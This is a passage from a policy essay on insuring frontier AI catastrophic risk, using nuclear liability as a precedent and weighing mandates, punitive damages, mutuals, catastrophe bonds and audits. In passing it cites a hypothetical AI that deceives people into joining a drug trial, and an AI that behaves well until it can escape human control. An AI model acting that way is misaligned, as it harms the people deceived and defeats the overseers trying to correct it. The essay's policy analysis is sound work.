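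It is hard to say how much each of these conditions contributed, because ANI doesn't claim to calculate the risk precisely. Arceneaux and colleagues report that actuarial assessment isn't possible for reactors and that insurers rely on "underwriting judgment". ANI's premiums did not change after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. That may have been correct, since American reactors differ from Japanese ones and the NRC soon required new safety measures. It could also mean that premiums respond little to new evidence from abroad.

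### Who made reactors safer

Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". Taylor's memo attributes the improvement to the NRC's requirements after Three Mile Island. The NRC required changes to the backup system that supplies cooling water to the steam generators, making it 5 to 100 times as reliable. It also ordered better control rooms and emergency procedures that operators could follow before they knew what had gone wrong. From 1991, every operator had to pass part of the licensing test on a simulator.

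The industry also acted through INPO, which evaluated each plant using experienced staff from other plants, accredited training programmes, and studied the causes of unplanned automatic shutdowns. Such shutdowns fell to about 1.6 per reactor in 1990, close to the industry's goal of 1.5. Taylor concluded that the shares of the improvement due to the NRC, INPO and individual companies "cannot be measured".

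An NRC official had an obvious reason to stress the NRC's work, and the lack of any mention of insurers in the memo doesn't prove that they did nothing. But the premium itself was probably a weak incentive. A 40 percent surcharge on the average liability premium in 1981 would have been about $150,000 a year. NEIL's policy at the time paid up to $2 million a week, or about $286,000 a day, for replacement electricity, which cost well above that in most regions. An operator therefore had far more to gain from avoiding one day's shutdown than from a better rating. If insurers did improve safety, they more likely did so through inspections and the threat of withdrawing legally required cover than through price.

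### The liability cap as a subsidy

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy to the nuclear industry, according to EBSCO's summary of the law. The cap means operators don't have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Fukushima caused more than $200 billion of damage. If an American accident cost $200 billion, the two layers of cover would pay about $16.3 billion. Victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $184 billion or so unless Congress found another way to raise the money.

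The value of this protection depends on the probability of an accident, which the insurers and the government disagreed about. If a $200 billion accident had a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor-year, the uncovered part would cost an average of $1.84 million per reactor each year, or about $175 million for all 95. At 1 in a million, it would cost a tenth as much.

Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the Act has cost the public almost nothing so far. This is true, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a promise to bear a rare loss has value even in years when the loss doesn't happen. A better argument for the Act is that operators accepted something close to strict liability, compulsory insurance, and a duty to pay for one another's accidents in return.

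ANI can lose at most $500 million under a site's policy, apart from a small guarantee in case some operators don't pay their share. As with other liability policies, this limit makes the premium a poor measure of how bad the worst accident could be, even in this unusually favourable market.

### Ninety-five reactors and one model

Some proposals for insuring frontier AI copy the reactor operators' shared payments or NEIL's mutual structure. But reactors stay in one place, need a licence, and change slowly enough that an inspection stays useful for months. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and thousands of businesses run the model in different ways.

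Reactor accidents also spread less easily than AI failures. A pump that fails in Pennsylvania doesn't make pumps fail in Texas, so operators of undamaged reactors can help pay for a damaged one. Shared payments could still work for AI if a failure hit many users of one model but left other developers' models unaffected. However, there are only a few frontier developers. If five had to raise the same $15.8 billion that the operators of 95 reactors can provide, each would owe more than $3 billion.

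AI models are easier to test than reactors, because no one can cause a meltdown just to study it. But nuclear accidents are easier to define and trace. American Nuclear Insurers' policy covers harm from the hazardous properties of nuclear material, and after a large release there is usually little doubt about which plant it came from. An AI insurer would have to define a catastrophe that could begin with a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an agent acting on its own, and then establish which model caused it.

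## Proposals for a market in frontier AI risk

No insurer appears to sell catastrophe cover to frontier developers, so there is no premium to compare with what developers publish about that risk. Lawyers, insurers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to create such a premium, while a rival group would rather rely on auditors.

### Compulsory insurance

Liability insurance pays only what the customer legally owes, so requiring companies to buy it does little unless they can be held liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a state advisory group that had suggested insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of their risks.

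Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes changing the liability and insurance rules together, following the nuclear precedent. The plan covers "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, or the threat, such as a biological weapon. The developer would be liable without fault and would be the only company victims could sue. It would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability.

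Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so the cap is less of a favour to them than it looks. Trout argues that a cap set well above a developer's assets and backed by insurance improves on that limit. Trout thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably only make developers do less, without making anyone more careful. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance.

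Making the developer the only defendant would also make its premium more informative. Developers' contracts currently leave deployers with much of the loss from a faulty model. Trout's rule would shift that loss back to the developer's own policy, at least for catastrophes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would have a similar effect. It makes frontier developers strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, destroy $1 billion of property or badly disrupt critical infrastructure. It exempts deployers and voids contracts that make them cover the developer's losses. The bill's published summary does not mention a duty to insure.

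The effect of a duty to insure depends largely on how a legislature writes it. In 2025 Trout compared two versions. A broad law might require many AI companies to hold policies of about $100 million. Insurers would compete for that business without studying the risk much, and the largest developers would meet the requirement through their own captives. Trout prefers a law that covers only the few companies at the frontier, requires limits of $2 billion or more, names the catastrophes that the policy can't exclude, and bars captives owned by a single developer.

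Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer limits of a few hundred million dollars for 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, compared with 0.3 to 3 percent for ordinary professional cover for technology companies. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. If half of a 10 percent premium paid for expected losses, and any loss used up the whole limit, the insurer would be expecting a catastrophe every 20 years on average. Probably few insurers believe that. A large part of the price would reflect their dislike of unfamiliar risks, and an outsider couldn't tell how large a part. Trout also expects insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million, a quarter of what the law would require.

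Compulsory cover wouldn't automatically make premiums public. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a version in which insurers must disclose their risk assessments and are liable for false ones. Outsiders could learn more from these assessments than from the premium, because an assessment can give the expected loss without the loading.

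Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can model AI risks accurately. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, set high where there is little evidence, and that insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a loss history. This is a good reason to think cover could exist, but a weaker reason to think its price would be informative. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognized it, but that they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic. A law could make insurers search for new dangers, as Trout suggests, but premiums would still leave out any that nobody had thought of.

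Causation would also be harder to prove than after a reactor accident. Reddy points out that if a model's answers contributed to a biological attack through several steps, victims would struggle to show that the developer caused their injuries. Reddy thinks the law would need presumptions in the victims' favour and transparency rules that let investigators reconstruct the chain of events. Without them, an insurer could charge little for a dangerous model because it expected to win in court.

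### The bills so far

As of early December 2026, no American bill appears to require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. The closest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil thinks an amendment could add an insurance provision to the bill.

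An Illinois bill, *SB3444*, would move the law in the other direction. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May. If it became law, a developer's insurer would have few catastrophes left to price, because publishing those documents would help remove the developer's liability for them.

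### Punitive damages for near misses

Even a compulsory policy pays only up to its limit, which a catastrophe could exceed. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants courts to address that risk through the smaller accidents that may come first. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. In Weil's example, an AI system can't recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it manipulates some into joining. A few suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their injuries are ordinary in scale, but the case shows that the system deceives people to reach its goal.

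Suppose a break-in like the one at Hugging Face did $5 million of damage, and a court found that one such break-in in 1,000 would become a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would owe $5 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. If it had a 2 percent chance per year of causing such a break-in, the punitive damages would raise its expected cost from $100,000 a year to about $20 million. An insurer that covered them would have to include the risk of a catastrophe in its premium, even if no catastrophe ever occurred. But some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states, the developer would pay them itself and its premium would stay the same, although the court's estimate of the risk would be public.

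The method depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deter harms 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable amount, but only 10 times as large with 10 near misses. If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion, 10 near misses per catastrophe would be enough to deter a $1 trillion disaster. Weil's essay on auditors gives an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, and deterring a disaster that large would take 160 near misses per catastrophe.

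The most worrying systems might show the fewest warning signs. Weil acknowledges that an AI that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts have never used punitive damages this way and that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the multiple in the example is 200. Trout also expects judges' and juries' estimates of catastrophic risk to vary widely from case to case, so a developer might get better value from good lawyers than from safety work.

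### A government fee set by a survey of experts

Trout proposes instead that the government insure these risks and charge developers a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they were in a regular survey. If the agency valued a disaster at $10 trillion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000 for a given run, the fee would be $1 billion.

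Developers would have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout would discourage this with a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted:

score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether a training run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Respondents predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Each yes scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, and each no scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer is the most likely to prove more common than predicted. The rule works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's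 answers when setting that developer's fee.

The fee would directly estimate catastrophic risk, with no loading for an insurer's capital or profit, and the government would presumably publish the scale. But the scoring rule rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if most of them shared a mistaken belief, the fee would reflect it. The experts also wouldn't lose money in a disaster, whereas insurers would, which was the reason for trusting insurers. Trout says the method needs more testing.

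Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. Unless the government also adjusted it for each company's precautions, two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same, even if one had much better safeguards.

### An insurer owned by rival developers

Several authors propose that developers insure one another through a mutual. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that such an insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Dattani's company, AIUC, would probably gain from such a market. Trout and colleagues also favour a mutual, partly because its members would share the cost of safety research that no single company wants to pay for.

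A mutual's inspectors could know more than any outside insurer's, since members could lend it their engineers. They might also have real power over a careless member. The sources for Trout's 2024 nuclear paper describe a case in which a company ignored warnings, and INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, took them to the company's board and its regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

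Each member of a mutual insurer would have good reason to object if a rival paid too little. Suppose five developers form a mutual, and one has expected losses of $100 million a year but pays only $40 million. The other four have to cover the missing $60 million, or $15 million each. This incentive to object should make the mutual good at ranking its members by risk.

A mutual insurer might still misjudge how dangerous its members are as a group. If each of five members had expected losses of $100 million and paid a premium of $40 million, none would be subsidizing another, and all five could tell the public that their own insurer considered them fairly safe. The shortfall would appear only after an accident, when the mutual asked its members for more money. A mutual also returns any surplus to its members, so the premium is only a first estimate of what its cover costs.

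Trout would push developers to form a mutual by threatening them with a worse arrangement. If they failed to form one, the government would make insurance companies cover them through a joint pool. The pool would charge higher premiums than a mutual and its insurers would know less about the technology, but unlike the developers, they would have no AI products of their own to protect.

Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, which under negligence law could even hold safety back. Courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry, so a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore wants strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whatever the industry standard is.

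A mutual would also raise an antitrust problem, because its members would be competitors agreeing on safety rules and sharing confidential information about unreleased models. If cover were compulsory, they could keep a new rival out of the market by refusing to insure it. American antitrust law leaves much of the insurance business to the states, but this protection doesn't extend to boycotts, so Congress might have to exempt the mutual and give a regulator power over who could join. That would be politically difficult. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) quotes with approval a post in which Senator Josh Hawley mocked AI executives who "want an antitrust exemption as a reward" for warning about their own products. The post doesn't mention insurance, but an insurer owned by their companies would meet the same suspicion.

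Another proposal would share the losses without creating an insurer. An article in Lawfare suggests making all frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt one can't pay, much as insurance companies in each American state cover a failed insurer's customers. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another. But nobody would pay anything until a disaster happened, so there would be no price that outsiders could use to judge a developer's safety.

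### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors take the place of an insurer. They put up money, usually to cover hurricanes or earthquakes, and lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version for AI. A special company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon for bearing the risk.

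The coupon has two parts:

coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

The risk multiple measures how much extra investors want for taking the risk. Reti and Weil guess that an AI bond would lose an average of 2 percent of its money per year and that investors would demand a multiple of 4 to 6. The coupon would then be 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their bonds could hold about $350 million to $500 million. That is at most twice OpenAI's reported insurance limit, though Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

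An outsider can reverse the calculation. If a disaster would cost investors everything:

implied chance per year = coupon ÷ (1 + risk multiple)

| Coupon | Risk multiple | Implied chance of the disaster per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | 12%, or about 1 in 8 |
| 12% | 2 | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| 12% | 5 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| 12% | 11 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

Nobody knows the right multiple for AI. Past catastrophe bonds have mostly had multiples of about 2 to 5, with higher multiples for risks that were new or hard to model. AI bonds would probably need a higher one still, because a disaster would also drive down the AI shares that many investors own. If this raised the multiple from 5 to 7, the coupon would rise from 12 to 16 percent even though the risk hadn't changed. An outsider who still assumed a multiple of 5 would conclude that the risk had grown by a third.

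Comparisons between developers would be more reliable. If two developers sold bonds with the same terms on the same day, at coupons of 12 and 18 percent, investors would seem to consider the second developer 1.5 times as risky, provided the multiple was the same for both. Investors could also trade the bonds, so prices could react to an incident within days, while an insurer would not consider it until renewal. Outsiders would have a fair chance of seeing these prices, since the trade publication Artemis already lists the terms of many bonds.

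The risk measured by the bond's price would depend on the event that triggered payment. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but slow, and the bond would depend on lawsuits, as liability insurance does. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about blame, but every developer's bond would carry much the same risk. Reti and Weil also consider a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. Investors could lose money on that trigger even if nobody sued, so the bond's price could reflect the risk of some near misses that liability premiums leave out. But it would be hard to choose an event that reliably indicated a catastrophe and that neither side could dispute.

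Reti and Weil would also tie each developer's coupon to a safety index built from outside evaluations, so that safer companies paid less. This would reward precautions, but the coupon would mostly reflect the evaluators' opinion. The investors' opinion would show in the price they paid for the bond. If a bond with a 12 percent coupon sold for well under its face value, investors would be demanding a higher return than the coupon rate based on the index.

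Trout and colleagues doubt that catastrophe bonds alone could establish a price for frontier risk. Developers know far more than investors, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before the bonds were sold. Investors must also put up the whole sum in advance, which makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber market. Reti and Weil answer that developers would have to disclose risk data and accept outside audits before anyone would buy the bonds. That seems right, but investors would then be relying largely on the audits. The bond price would also leave out the very worst cases, since investors have no reason to charge for a disaster after which money would be worthless.

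### Government backstops and subsidized cover

Governments have stepped in before to cover losses that insurers and investors could not. After the 11 September attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft whose lenders required cover. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that shares insurers' terrorism losses. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI catastrophe would lead insurers to withdraw cover in a similar way, and they want a public commitment in place beforehand.

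Trout and colleagues suggest covering AI risk in layers like those the Price-Anderson Act created for nuclear reactors, with private insurers paying first, the industry next and the government last. CSIS recommends the same structure in a September 2026 plan by Gregory Allen. Allen writes that Trout and colleagues sketched a version for AI with about $500 million from insurers and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. But the figures in their text, $500 million and $13 billion, are for nuclear power, and they call the proportions in their AI diagram illustrative. Nobody has yet worked out how large the layers should be for AI.

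A government backstop can make the private premium less informative. In this hypothetical example, two developers are equally likely to cause a $400 million loss, but one is ten times as likely to cause a $100 billion disaster. Insurers pay the first $500 million of any loss, and the government pays the rest.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a $400 million loss | 1% | 1% |
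| Chance per year of a $100 billion loss | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Insurers' expected payment per year | $4.05 million | $4.5 million |
| Government's expected payment per year | $9.95 million | $99.5 million |

Developer B's expected harm is more than seven times A's, but its insurers would charge only about 11 percent more. If the government's layer were free, nobody would have to estimate the rest of the difference. Any policy limit keeps losses above it out of the premium, but free public cover also removes the developer's reason to find someone who would price them. Such cover may make developers less careful too. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

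The government could charge for its layer, but the fee would need to reflect risk to reward safety. Reactor operators used to pay the government a fee based only on a plant's maximum power output, so they paid the same for a safer plant of the same size. In the example, a fee that matched the risk would be ten times as high for developer B, and publishing it would give outsiders a better measure of catastrophic risk than the private premium. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government share summary scores from classified tests of models' ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Insurers couldn't run those tests themselves, and the scores would let them set premiums using information that a developer's published profile may omit.

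Allen would prepare the backstop but delay introducing it until there was enough loss data to design it. The law would have to define an AI catastrophe precisely, because an unclear definition could leave victims waiting years for payment. After the NotPetya attack, for example, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion. They settled only in January 2024.

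### China's guidelines

China is expanding AI insurance to speed up the technology's adoption. On 2 March 2026, four government agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, which name AI as a priority. According to CSIS, they call for specialized products and a national system of risk reserves, starting with pilot regions around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry.

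More insurance coverage doesn't necessarily produce more information about risk. If a state reserve absorbs the losses, or officials want premiums low enough to encourage adoption, insurers have less reason to find out which customers are dangerous. Some subsidies obscure differences in risk less than others. If the state paid 40 percent of every premium, a company that was twice as risky would still pay twice as much. But if the state told insurers to offer every AI company the same affordable rate, the premium wouldn't reflect any company's risk. CSIS doesn't describe how Chinese insurers set these premiums, so it is unclear which case is closer to what happens in China.

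### Incident reports and clearer exclusions

The cheapest part of Allen's plan is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously to NIST, the US standards agency, in exchange for some legal protection. This arrangement is modeled on an aviation system that NASA has run since 1976, to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports of near misses and other problems every year. Reporting would be compulsory for serious incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois already gives frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, under a law signed in July 2026.

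Such a database would show outsiders failures that never became claims, and over time it would let researchers check whether companies with higher premiums had more incidents. Allen expects actuaries to estimate basic failure rates from it, but that may be too optimistic for the voluntary reports. NASA warns that its aviation reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them. An AI database would have the same weakness unless the compulsory part were broad, and estimating rates would also require records of how much companies used their systems. Allen also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because knowing that a system invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. This is less true of prompt injection, where a detailed report could show others how to repeat the attack.

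To address silent cover, Allen also wants state insurance commissioners to agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, identify the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, which shows how late a company can learn what its policies cover. Clear statements wouldn't produce a price by themselves, but an insurer that has stated it covers AI has to consider what to charge for it, and a customer that knows it has no cover may look for some.

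### Auditors instead of premiums

Many policymakers would rather have experts inspect developers directly. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against safety goals. Connecticut passed a law this year that lets its consumer protection department license up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. A draft of the federal bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have required licensed verifiers to review large frontier developers every six months, with full access to unredacted documents.

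An audit can cover what a premium leaves out. Auditors can examine a model before its release, describe a weakness that has never led to a claim, and consider disasters far larger than any policy limit. They can also explain their reasons, whereas a premium combines many judgments into one number.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay these verifiers, who would lose business if they were strict. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but it would need technical expertise to identify them, and its lack of that expertise is the main argument for private verifiers. Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the crash-test body that car insurers fund. It also rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys. The people harmed by a rogue AI might likewise have no connection to its developer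 or users.

Allen replies in the CSIS paper, which Fathom funded, that credit rating agencies had no comparable public supervision before 2008. Allen adds that Connecticut and Ohio's proposals would forbid a verifier's staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still want to keep a large client. Allen's strongest point is that an insurer relying on a verifier's reports would have its own money at risk, since it would stop accepting the reports if bad ones led to losses. This applies only if the developer buys substantial insurance, which none of the audit bills appears to require.

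Weil concedes that a premium would be "an honest signal only where the insurer's capital is at stake", so he would keep public oversight for the most extreme risks.

The crash-test institute's published ratings also suggest a way to use insurers' knowledge without seeing their premiums. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers fund a similar body for AI, though its job would be harder. The institute can buy a car from a dealer, while an AI body would need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Car insurers can also compare ratings with claims from millions of vehicles, and no such records exist for frontier models.

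Outside audits are arriving before a market in frontier AI risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report on a White House announcement. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, Weil's objection will apply to all six. The public will also need to see the auditors' findings. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report became public only because Anthropic allowed it.
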